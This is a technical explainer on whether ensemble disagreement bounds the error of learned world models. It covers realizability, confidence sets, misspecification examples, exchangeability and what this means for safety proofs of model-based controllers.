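# When ensemble disagreement bounds model error: the realizability assumption

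## World models, ensembles and the claim that disagreement bounds error

A world model predicts what happens next in a system, given the system's current state and an action. For a walking robot, the state might be the angle and speed of every joint, and the action might be a command to each motor. The model would then predict the joint angles and speeds a fiftieth of a second later. Engineers can write such a model by hand from physics or fit a neural network to recordings of the system. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, uses the term both for networks that predict the state directly and for networks that first compress their observations into a shorter code and then predict the code.

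An agent with a world model can try thousands of action sequences inside the model and carry out only the best one in reality. But the model is wrong somewhere, and nobody can measure its error at states that the recordings do not contain. Researchers therefore often train an ensemble of models on the same recordings and measure how much their predictions differ. They take the error to be small where the predictions nearly agree.

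Ensemble disagreement is guaranteed to bound model error if two conditions hold. First, the true dynamics, the rule by which the real system moves from one state to the next, must belong to the set of models the ensemble represents. Learning theorists call this condition realizability. Second, the ensemble members must sample that set widely enough.

### Training the members and computing the spread

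The training data are $N$ recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions fit the recorded $s'$. Two networks that start from the same weights and are trained on the same data in the same order end up identical, so an ensemble needs some source of variety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) gave each member its own dataset of $N$ transitions, drawn with replacement from the original $N$. A given transition is missing from a member's dataset with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% when $N$ is large.

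Many later ensembles skip the resampling. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered ensembles as a simple non-Bayesian way to estimate how uncertain a network's prediction is. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) follows them in holding that, for deep networks, different random starting weights and different batches of data are enough without resampling. Neither method searches for models that disagree as much as the data allow, so the models differ only as much as training happens to make them.

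Write $f_m(s,a)$ for the next state that member $m$ predicts, with $M$ members in all. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the usual formulas for the ensemble's mean prediction and for the variance across members:

$$\mu(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\right\|^2 .$$

The square root of $v$ is the standard deviation across members. Some researchers instead measure spread by the range of the predictions, as *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for predicted rewards.

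Suppose the five members of an ensemble predict that a robot will move at 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres per second. The mean is 1.00 and the standard deviation is about 0.014. If the robot actually moves at 1.30 metres per second, the mean prediction is off by 0.30, or about 21 standard deviations. The spread is calculated only from the predictions, so it can be small even when they are all far from the true speed.

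What the formula does capture follows from a short calculation. Let $f^*(s,a)$ be the true next state. Because the members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero, the average squared error of the members splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|f_m-f^*\right\|^2=\left\|\mu-f^*\right\|^2+v .$$

So the variance is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. This requires no assumption about the world, because if models disagree about a single true value, at least some of them are wrong. The variance alone gives no upper bound, because comparing the members cannot reveal the error they have in common, $\|\mu-f^*\|^2$.

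### Noise in the system and doubt about the model

Many systems are random, or random as far as anyone can record. The usual design for robot dynamics, as Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe it, has each member predict a bell curve over next states, with a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, in place of a single value. For one state variable the variance of the pooled prediction is

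$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum estimates noise in the system itself, called aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand sum is the spread of the member means, which represents uncertainty about which model is right, called epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the noise.

Model error has to be defined differently for random and deterministic systems. Even a perfect model of a fair coin, which gives heads a probability of one half, cannot predict the next toss. For a random system, model error therefore has to mean the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states, and a mismatch with one outcome is little evidence of error. For a deterministic system with point predictions, it is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state.

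### Ranking, sizing and bounding

People use ensemble spread for three purposes that are easy to confuse. They may use it to rank situations by how wrong the model tends to be, to estimate the typical size of the error, or to set an upper bound on the error.

Ranking is enough for deciding where to gather more data, or for cutting a simulated run short once the spread passes a tuned threshold. The natural test is a rank correlation, which ignores units and scale. Sizing also requires the spread to match the magnitude of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the spread, about 68% of them should fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured both properties on an ensemble model of a four-legged robot. For forecasts a hundred steps long, the rank correlation between spread and error was +0.90,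 yet on the released model only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation. This result covers one robot and one dataset, but it is enough to show that good ranking does not guarantee good sizing.

A bound is different in kind, because it is a claim about every state and action in some region:

$$d\big(\hat f(s,a),\,f^*(s,a)\big)\le u(s,a)\quad\text{for all }(s,a),$$

where $\hat f$ is the model in use, $d$ a measure of distance and $u$ some function of the ensemble's predictions, such as a multiple of the standard deviation. One exception refutes the claim, and no finite set of test points in a continuous state space proves it. Only this claim is a guarantee.

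*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a bound of this kind to guarantee a minimum for the total reward a policy would earn in reality. The method trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, entirely inside a world model learned from a fixed dataset, and it subtracts a penalty $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each reward. A policy's total reward in the model differs from its total in reality only because the model predicts the wrong next states. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, and each further step into the future discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$, then no state is worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. One wrong prediction can therefore change the total by at most $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance between the predicted and the true distribution. If $\lambda$ equals that multiplier and the upper bound $u$ replaces the unknown distance, the penalized total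 in the model can never exceed the total that the policy would earn in reality.

With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier equals 99. A distance of only 0.01 then removes 0.99 units of reward at that step, so a bound has to be tight as well as true to be useful.

Yu and colleagues call a function that satisfies the inequality an "admissible error estimator", and their theorem assumes that one is available. In their experiments, they used the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for its own bell curve. That quantity relies on the noise term and does not measure disagreement between members, and they concede that it "lacks theoretical guarantees". On a benchmark of simulated robots, the method outscored the competing methods on all three "mixed" datasets. On another dataset, from a one-legged hopper, it scored 23.7, while plain imitation of the recorded behaviour scored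 111.9. The theorem limits how much worse the new policy can perform than the policy that produced the data, but this limit requires an admissible estimator and does not apply when a heuristic is used instead.

### Why a safety proof needs the bound

A true upper bound is most needed when someone wants to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

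Even a flawless proof that a robot never hits a person in the model applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model describes it correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a small calculation. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The specification then holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but about 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, which is too low for a safety guarantee. Using the formula requires an upper bound on $\epsilon$, which can't be derived just from knowing which steps are riskier than others or what the typical error is.

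An ensemble could in principle provide the limit in another form. Starting from the present state, a verifier computes the model's prediction, adds every state within distance $u(s,a)$ of it, repeats the step from each state in the enlarged set, and checks that the resulting tube of states contains no unsafe ones. If $u$ bounds the error, the real trajectory stays inside the tube, by induction on the steps. If the real system leaves the tube even once, the proof no longer applies from then on.

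Frauenknecht and colleagues describe UPSi, a safety filter that computes reachable sets from an ensemble. They state explicitly that the estimate it builds on assumes the ensemble is a consistent and unbiased estimator of the real dynamics wherever its spread is low enough. The conclusion about the physical machine therefore depends on that assumption, even if the reachable sets are rigorous. In their discussion of world models, Dalrymple and colleagues consider how such an assumption might be checked, and they rank a trained black-box simulator at Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5.

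### What an optimizer does to a model's errors

A model that is accurate on average can still mislead an agent that plans with it, because the agent picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, and a model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. The plan with the highest estimate will look better than it is by a little over three standard deviations on average.

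Researchers call the resulting failure model exploitation. Bista points out that a policy trained to earn a high predicted return can find and exploit the model's blind spots. Subtracting a penalty for spread helps if large errors always come with large spread. But it also steers the search towards states where predicted reward is high and the members agree closely, including states where they all make the same error. Good average calibration on the recorded data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the states an optimizer will choose.

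Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give the idea a precise form. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $T$. Two sets of dynamics $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi),$$

so that a planner who trusts one of them prefers the worse policy under the other. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that exploitation is unavoidable on any sufficiently rich set of policies, such as all rules that assign a probability to each action in each state. The only exceptions are a model under which every policy earns the same and a model that ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true dynamics do.

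The obvious objection is that a reversal may be too small to matter, and the authors grant it. They therefore also ask when reversals larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ are impossible. With rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient condition is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta},$$

where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which the planner looks ahead and $\delta$ is the largest distance between the model's and the true next-state distributions at any state and action. For a horizon of 10 steps the condition leaves room for reversals of about $100\delta$, and for a horizon of 100 steps, about $10{,}000\delta$. The reassurance is real, but it takes $\delta$ as an input, and $\delta$ is a worst case over every state and action. It is the very number that a bound on model error would have to supply.

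### The assumption in half a sentence

Since nobody knows the true dynamics, we need an observable proxy for that worst case. Frauenknecht and colleagues propose epistemic uncertainty, computed from ensemble disagreement, on the condition of "assuming sufficient model capacity". In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) state this condition in nearly the same words when they explain why agreement among ensemble members indicates a reliable model.

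Learning theory has more exact terms for what that half-sentence assumes. The hypothesis class is the set of all models that a learning method could in principle return, such as every function that a network of a given design can compute. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true dynamics. Misspecification means that no model in the class equals the true dynamics. The best a learner can then return is the best-in-class model, the member closest to the truth under some stated measure of distance.

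Misspecification means that the model class does not contain the true dynamics, which is a separate problem from noise or a shortage of data. If the class contains only straight lines and a robot's leg responds to the ground with a sudden jolt, more recordings will make the ensemble members agree more closely, but they will not converge to the true dynamics. A large neural network can fit almost any curve, but it cannot make up for a variable that nobody recorded. If the robot's sensors do not register whether the floor is wet, no function of the recorded state and action predicts the next step correctly on both wet and dry floors. Even if the class does contain the true dynamics, five trained networks may not be a fair sample of the class.

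## Why the true dynamics must lie inside the set of models

Any claim about an ensemble involves three nested sets of models. The largest is the hypothesis class $\mathcal F$, which engineers fix before they see any data by choosing a network design or a formula. The data then make most of the class implausible, and the models that remain plausible form the confidence set $\mathcal F_N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. The smallest set is the ensemble, a handful of models that are at best a sample from $\mathcal F_N$.

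Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, build the confidence set around the model $\hat f$ that has the smallest total squared error on the data. Write $x$ for a state and action together. A model stays in the set if its predictions at the recorded inputs are close enough to those of $\hat f$:

$$\mathcal F_N=\Big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\|^2\le\beta\Big\}.$$

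A larger $\beta$ keeps more models. The width of the set at $x$ is the largest difference between the predictions of any two models in it:

$$w(x)=\sup_{f,g\in\mathcal F_N}\|f(x)-g(x)\|.$$

Now suppose that the true dynamics $f^*$ and the model in use $\hat f$ both belong to $\mathcal F_N$. Then the error $\|\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\|$ is itself a difference between two models in the set, and $w(x)$ is the largest such difference. Therefore

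$$\|\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\|\le w(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The same bound holds for the mean of several models in $\mathcal F_N$, because the mean is no further from $f^*$ than its members are on average. So $w$ can serve as the upper bound $u$ that a safety proof needs.

The statistical argument is needed only to show that $f^*$ is in the confidence set. Osband and Van Roy prove that, for a suitable $\beta$, all their confidence sets contain $f^*$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where the user picks $\delta$. Their proof assumes realizability, because the observations it considers are of some $f^*\in\mathcal F$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the same assumption in its lemma on confidence widths.

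In practice, we can observe only the range of a trained ensemble's predictions, which cannot exceed $w(x)$ and may be much smaller if the members sample $\mathcal F_N$ poorly. The example below avoids this problem because its confidence set has an exact formula.

### A drag law of the wrong shape

Let $v$ now be a speed, and let the true drag on a vehicle be $v^2$ in suitable units. An engineer believes that drag is proportional to speed, so the hypothesis class is $f_c(v)=cv$, with $c$ unknown. The engineer starts from a flat prior on $c$ and measures the drag at 300 speeds, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with noise of known standard deviation 0.1.

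Least squares gives

$$\hat c=\frac{\sum_i v_i\cdot v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}\approx\frac{1/4}{1/3}=0.75$$

apart from a small effect of the noise. The posterior for $c$ is a bell curve around this value with standard deviation $0.1/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}=0.1/\sqrt{100}=0.01$. The predicted drag at speed $v$ therefore has a posterior standard deviation of $0.01v$.

At $v=3$ the model predicts a drag of 2.25, but the true drag is 9. The error is 6.75 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.03, so the true drag is 225 standard deviations from the prediction. With 30,000 measurements over the same speeds, the standard deviation falls to 0.003 but the error stays at 6.75, which is now 2,250 standard deviations.

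The fit looks tolerable within the measured range. The model is exactly right at $v=0.75$, overestimates the drag by at most 0.14 at lower speeds, and underestimates it by 0.25 at $v=1$. These errors are about as large as the noise. A plot of the residuals could show the curve, but that is a separate check from computing the spread.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) tabulates the same behaviour for an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The true output is $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$, which curves slightly downwards because of friction. The model is a straight line $\beta x$ whose slope should equal the machine's ideal efficiency, 0.65. With 11 observations at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimated slope is 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.023, about 5 standard deviations too low. The estimate is 11 standard deviations too low with 31 observations and 17 with 91. O'Hagan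 concludes that "[w]ith more data we become more sure of these wrong values."

His table also shows that the best straight line depends on where the data lie. With unlimited data, the slope is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, but 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. The best fit of the drag model also depends on the range of the data, since measurements from 0 up to a top speed $L$ give $\hat c=0.75L$. A model that fits best at the speeds the engineer measured may fit poorly at other speeds. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), who studied the simple machine in detail, warn that ignoring the difference between model and reality may give "biased and over-confident" estimates and predictions.

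### The approximate version

Few engineers believe that their class contains the exact truth. A more realistic hope is that some model in the confidence set comes close. Let

$$e(x)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal F_N}\|g(x)-f^*(x)\|$$

be the distance, at the point $x$, from the truth to the nearest prediction in the set. For any $g$ in the set, the triangle inequality gives $\|\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\|\le\|\hat f(x)-g(x)\|+\|g(x)-f^*(x)\|$. The first distance on the right is at most $w(x)$, and the second can be brought as close to $e(x)$ as one likes by the choice of $g$. Since $\hat f$ is itself in the set, its error is also at least $e(x)$, so

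$$e(x)\le\|\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\|\le w(x)+e(x).$$

As the data accumulate and the width goes to zero, the error at $x$ tends to $e(x)$. A narrow confidence set therefore implies a small error at $x$ only if $e(x)$ is also small.

Suppose the engineer had limited $c$ in advance to values between 0 and 3. Here is what happens to the predictions at $v=3$, with the central 95% of the posterior as the confidence set:

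| Set of models | Values of $c$ | Predicted drag at $v=3$ | Width $w$ | Gap $e$ to the true drag of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | 0 to 3 | 0 to 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Confidence set, 300 measurements | 0.73 to 0.77 | 2.19 to 2.31 | 0.12 | 6.69 |
| Confidence set, 30,000 measurements | 0.748 to 0.752 | 2.244 to 2.256 | 0.012 | 6.744 |

Before the fit, the range of predictions at $v=3$ only just includes the true drag, because the model with $c=3$ predicts it correctly. The range's width of 9 is a valid but hardly useful bound on an error of 6.75. The fit then discards $c=3$, which predicts a drag of 3 at $v=1$ where the engineer measured about 1, so the remaining predictions no longer span the truth at $v=3$.

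For each speed $v$ from 0 to 3, the model in the class with $c=v$ predicts the correct value, $v^2$, but each speed needs a different model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified only if it generates the data under a single parameter value, so here one value of $c$ would have to work for all speeds.

Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, base a method on this distinction. They fit quick-to-compute formulas for the energy of a group of atoms to quantum-chemistry calculations, which have almost no noise. For each data point, they define the set of parameter values that reproduce it exactly. Any model with an adjustable constant has such values for every point, but under misspecification no single value belongs to all of the sets. The ordinary posterior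 still shrinks to one value as the data grow. Swinburne and Perez show that a distribution over parameters must put some weight in each of these sets if its prediction error is to stay finite as the noise vanishes.

For the drag data, that requirement would spread $c$ over the whole range from 0 to 1. The ensemble would then cover every measured drag, which the ordinary posterior doesn't. At $v=3$, however, its predictions would run from 0 to 3, still far below 9. Covering the data is an improvement where there are data, but it carries over to other inputs only if the model is wrong there in similar ways.

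The $e$ in the inequality is the distance from the true drag to the confidence set, which can be far larger than the distance to the whole class of models. Among all the lines $cv$, the one with $c\approx2.49$ stays within 1.54 of the true drag at every speed from 0 to 3. Adding 1.54 to the fitted width of 0.12 would give a bound of 1.66, but the actual error is 6.75 because the fit has excluded that line from the confidence set.

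### Flexible classes

According to Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, replacing a crude model such as a straight line with a sufficiently flexible neural network removes only part of the systematic error. They divide this error into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best-in-class model, and it vanishes for sufficiently flexible networks. Estimation bias is the gap between the best-in-class model and the model that training returns on average. It comes from finite data and from regularization, the constraints that keep a network from fitting noise, and a larger class does not remove it.

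Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates quickly at the left end of its range, where there is almost no noise, and flattens out towards the right. The members of a deep ensemble failed to recover the curve on the left, yet their spread stayed low there. A flexible network could have represented the curve, but training did not return one that did. As in the drag example, though here with a much larger class, it isn't enough for $f^*$ to belong to $\mathcal F$ if the fit leaves it out. They advise reading such spreads as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove.

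### Why the gap does not show in the spread

The posterior standard deviation of the drag coefficient is $0.1/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$, which depends on the noise level and the speeds but not on the measured drags. If the true drag had been $v^3$, or a sine wave, the engineer would still have computed 0.03 at $v=3$. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) point out in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a far more flexible model, also does not depend on the observed values when its settings are fixed.

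Trained networks are different because their weights do depend on the measured outcomes. Their spread may therefore react to a poor fit, but it need not. The fit can also treat model error as noise. If the engineer had to estimate the noise level along with $c$, the curvature would make the estimated standard deviation 0.15 instead of 0.1, which would raise the spread at $v=3$ from 0.03 to only 0.045. Jiménez and colleagues found the same effect in their ensemble, which overestimated the noise where it failed to fit the curve.

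A more sophisticated calculation on the ensemble would not help. Suppose that in a second world the drag is $v^2$ up to $v=1$, as before, and then rises linearly to 2.25 at $v=3$. The engineer's measurements all lie below $v=1$, so both worlds can produce the same data, and therefore the same ensemble and spread. Yet the error at $v=3$ is 6.75 in one world and practically zero in the other. Any calculation that uses only the data and the fitted models would give the same error estimate in both worlds, so it would be wrong in at least one of them.

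A spread that goes to zero as data accumulate is not evidence that the true dynamics lie inside the set of models, or that they lie outside it. In *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, a paper on forecasting wind power, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) show that the epistemic variance vanishes because the posterior concentrates on the true parameter "(or the best-fit parameter in the function class)". The variance vanishes in both cases. In an example from *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026), the posterior mean moves further from the true parameters as the misspecification grows, but more data would still make the posterior collapse along every direction that the data inform. General theorems describe where a misspecified posterior settles, and Jewson notes that collecting more data generally cannot fix the problem.

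O'Hagan added an unknown function $\delta(x)$ to the straight line for his machine to represent the gap between the line and reality, and estimated both together. Within the range of the data, the predictions became good and improved with more observations. The data stopped at an effort of 4. At an effort of 6, more observations did not help, and the predictions got worse further out. For any slope there is some $\delta$ that reproduces reality perfectly, so the data determine the sum of the line and $\delta$ only where there are data. Beyond the data, $\delta$ has to come from prior knowledge.

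### Putting the gap in by hand

If someone does know how far the class is from the truth, a valid bound is possible. Bogunovic and Krause study a learner who searches for the input with the highest reward, when the true reward function lies within $\epsilon$ of some function in the class at every input. In the realizable case the error is at most $\beta_t\sigma(x)$ with high probability, where $\sigma(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation and $\beta_t$ a computable multiplier. Under misspecification, they write, such bounds "are no longer valid". Their repair raises the multiplier to

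$$\beta_t+\frac{\epsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}$$

after $t$ observations, with $\lambda$ the noise variance that the model assumes. This makes up for what misspecified data can do to the fit. The distance $\epsilon$ between the class and the truth comes on top.

For the drag model, $\epsilon=1.54$, $t=300$ and $\sqrt\lambda=0.1$. The extra term at $v=3$ is then $1.54\times173\times0.03\approx8.0$. Adding $\epsilon$ gives an allowance of about 9.5, which is more than the error of 6.75. With 30,000 measurements, $\sqrt t$ is ten times larger and $\sigma$ is ten times smaller, so the allowance stays the same, as it should, because the error does too. But calculating $\epsilon$ required comparing the class with the true drag law at speeds up to 3, and an engineer who could do that would not need the bound.

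Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that works without knowing $\epsilon$. Its guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best input, and contains a term proportional to the unknown $\epsilon$. The algorithm uses confidence bounds that they call "hallucinated" because the bounds may be invalid and may eliminate the best input, but they prove that a nearly optimal input remains. The guarantee is useful for making good decisions, but it doesn't quantify the error at a given point.

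### Sufficient but not necessary

The bound holds if the true dynamics are in the confidence set, but the spread can exceed the error in a particular case even if they are not. For example, two drag models with $c=2$ and $c=4$ predict 6 and 12 at $v=3$. If the true value is 9, each model is off by 3, while their predictions differ by 6. More generally, when the models predict a single number and the true value lies between the lowest and highest predictions, no model's error can exceed the range of the predictions.

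At a single speed, a model's error can be smaller than the gap between the two predictions even when the true drag lies outside them. At $v=5$ the models predict 10 and 20, and the true drag is 25. The model with $c=4$ is off by 5, which is less than the gap of 10. Its error is no larger than the gap at speeds from 2 to 6 but exceeds it at every other speed above zero, so an engineer who tested this model only between 2 and 6 would find no exception.

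A guarantee has to hold for every system that might be the true one, so it requires some assumption about the truth. Without one, for any prediction at an input not in the data and any finite bound on its error, some function agrees with all the recorded data and violates the bound at that input. Realizability, together with a confidence set that contains the true system, excludes such functions. Other assumptions, such as a limit on how steeply the drag can rise between $v=1$ and $v=3$, could also exclude them without requiring the true law to be one of the engineer's straight lines.

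## Why the members must be sampled widely enough

The width $w(x)$ is a maximum over every pair of models in the confidence set, and for a neural network nobody can calculate it. Engineers calculate the range of the $M$ members they have trained instead:

$$R(x)=\max_{m,n}\|f_m(x)-f_n(x)\|.$$

If all the members belong to $\mathcal F_N$, then every pair of members is also a pair of models in $\mathcal F_N$, so $R(x)\le w(x)$. Realizability gives the error the same upper bound, $\|\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\|\le w(x)$, but the error can still be larger than $R(x)$. A small range therefore implies a small error only if the members have been shown to come close to the extremes of the set.

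The problem appears in the drag example if the engineer switches to the better class $f(v)=av+bv^2$, which contains the true law ($a=0$, $b=1$) and so satisfies realizability. With the same 300 measurements, the predictions at $v=3$ from the 95% confidence set for the two coefficients span about 1.7. When the least-squares fit is close to the truth, the set contains the curve $-0.075v+1.103v^2$. This curve stays within 0.03 of the true drag at every measured speed, well below the noise of 0.1, but predicts 9.70 instead of 9 at $v=3$. If training happens to leave all five members near this curve, with predictions between 9.68 and 9.72, their range is 0.04 but the error is 0.70.

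### The ideal case

Suppose the posterior is exactly right, so that we can treat the truth as one random draw from it, and the members are $M$ further independent draws. Then swapping the truth with any member leaves every probability unchanged, a property called exchangeability.

If we sort the $M$ predictions of a single number together with the true value by size, the true value is equally likely to take each of the $M+1$ places. Smith and Hansen (2004) explain this for weather forecasts in *Extending the Limits of Ensemble Forecast Verification with the Minimum Spanning Tree*. The true value lies outside the range of the predictions only if it comes first or last, which has probability $2/(M+1)$.

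| Members | Chance that the truth lies outside their range |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 39 | 5% |
| 1,999 | 0.1% |
| 1,999,999 | one in a million |

In the calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, a 99.9% guarantee over a thousand steps required an error probability of one in a million per step. An engineer who relied on the range alone would need about two million members to reach that probability, even with perfect sampling. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), a study of neural-network weather forecasts, confirms the direction of the effect, since the truth fell outside the bounds of larger ensembles less often.

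A world model also predicts many numbers at once. If ten state variables vary independently, an ensemble of 39 members still leaves a 40% chance that at least one variable falls outside the range the members predict for it. Checking one variable at a time can also miss errors in how the variables are related. Smith and Hansen drew ensembles of eight from a two-dimensional chaotic system and compared them with "true" states whose two coordinates they had drawn separately. Each coordinate had the right distribution, but a test that used distances in the plane detected the mismatch.

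### The ambiguity decomposition

The range is one measure of spread, and the variance across members is another. Write $V(x)$ for this variance, since $v$ now stands for speed. Recall that the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean prediction $\mu$ plus this variance. Rearranging gives

$$\|\mu-f^*\|^2=\frac1M\sum_{m}\|f_m-f^*\|^2-V.$$

Researchers call this form the ambiguity decomposition. Because of the minus sign, an ensemble with more spread has a more accurate mean prediction if the average member error stays the same. Higher spread goes with a larger error in the mean prediction only where the average member error grows by more than the spread does.

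The decomposition also gives the exact condition for $k$ standard deviations to bound the error of the mean:

$$\|\mu-f^*\|\le k\sqrt V\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac1M\sum_m\|f_m-f^*\|^2\le(1+k^2)\,V.$$

For $k=1$, the members' average squared error must be at most $2V$, which is the average squared distance between two members picked at random, where the same member may be picked twice. So one standard deviation bounds the error when the members are, in this average sense, no further from the truth than from each other. If the robot moves at 1.30 metres per second and five members predict speeds between 0.98 and 1.02, the condition fails because their average squared error is about 225 times $2V$.

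Nobody can check the condition at a new state, because its left-hand side contains $f^*$. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove a more general decomposition for scoring rules under which only reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score. It splits the expected loss into bias, variance and entropy terms. The variance and entropy can be calculated from the models alone, but the bias requires the true distribution. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty but note that ensemble methods mainly quantify the variance.

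Exchangeability fills the gap on average. The truth is then as far from a member, in expected squared distance, as two different members are from each other, which is $\frac{2M}{M-1}\mathbb E[V]$. Subtracting $\mathbb E[V]$ gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|\mu-f^*\|^2=\frac{M+1}{M-1}\,\mathbb E[V].$$

The factor is 1.5 for five members and 1.05 for 39. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give it as $(M+1)/M$ because they divide by $M-1$ to calculate the variance. According to *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024), such corrections are needed because spread and error are both measured from the mean of a finite sample, which differs from the mean of the full distribution.

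A small ensemble therefore needs a large multiple of its standard deviation to bound the error, even when the sampling is perfect. If the posterior predictions are normally distributed, an interval of two standard deviations either side of a five-member mean contains the truth only 82% of the time, compared with 95% when the distribution's mean and standard deviation are known. Reaching 95% takes 3.4 standard deviations, and 99.9% takes 10.5.

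### Comparing real ensembles with the ideal

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, compared an ensemble of ten neural networks that predict river flow in 269 catchments in Western Canada with an exchangeable ensemble. The networks had the same design and training data but differed in their random starting weights and data order. They divided the standard deviation of the actual errors by the ensemble's spread, corrected for having only ten members, so an exchangeable ensemble would score 1. The ratio rose from 2.1 at low predicted flows to 4.3 in the highest tenth of predicted flows. It was about 18 for observed flows above any in the training period.

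Some of the gap comes from errors in the flow measurements, which increase the numerator but not the spread. Errors that all ten networks share, such as those from faulty weather inputs, cancel out of the spread. Gallant and Wilson therefore treat 1 as a baseline and put more weight on how the ratio changes with flow.

A ratio of 1 would not have proved exchangeability either. Dirkson and Buehner prove that a match between average spread and average squared error is necessary for a reliable ensemble but not sufficient. An ensemble can be too spread out in some situations and too narrow in others, and the two faults can cancel in the average. Another check is to tally where the truth ranks among the sorted members. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasts, explains that exchangeability makes this tally flat, while members that cluster too tightly tend to make it U-shaped.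 But Dirkson and Buehner show that an unreliable ensemble can also produce a flat tally.

### When an optimizer looks for agreement

The figures for the ideal case are averages at a query chosen independently of the ensemble members. But a planner that penalizes spread in their predictions favors queries where the members agree.

Suppose there are a thousand candidate queries. The posterior prediction at each is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, independent of the others, and the truth and five members are independent draws from it. At a query picked in advance, $V$ averages 0.8 and the squared error of the members' mean averages 1.2, which gives the factor of 1.5. If an optimizer instead picks the query where $V$ is smallest, $V$ averages only about 0.016 there. The expected squared error is still 1.2, because the members are close together by chance, which carries no information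 about how far the truth is from their mean. The factor rises to about 74, and the truth lies outside the range of the members about 88% of the time, up from 33%.

This example exaggerates the effect in two ways. First, it makes the posterior equally wide at every query, so low spread occurs only by chance. In a real model the posterior is usually narrower near the data, so low spread there partly reflects knowledge. Second, it treats predictions as independent. Predictions at neighbouring states tend to move together, so a thousand states give an optimizer less choice than a thousand independent draws. But among queries with equally wide posteriors, the optimizer still favours those where the sample understates the width.

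Drawing new members after the optimizer has chosen a query would solve the problem for that query, because the new members and the truth are again exchangeable given the data. If the optimizer then searches again with the new members, the problem returns. The width avoids this problem because it bounds the error at every $x$ at once, including whichever $x$ the optimizer picks.

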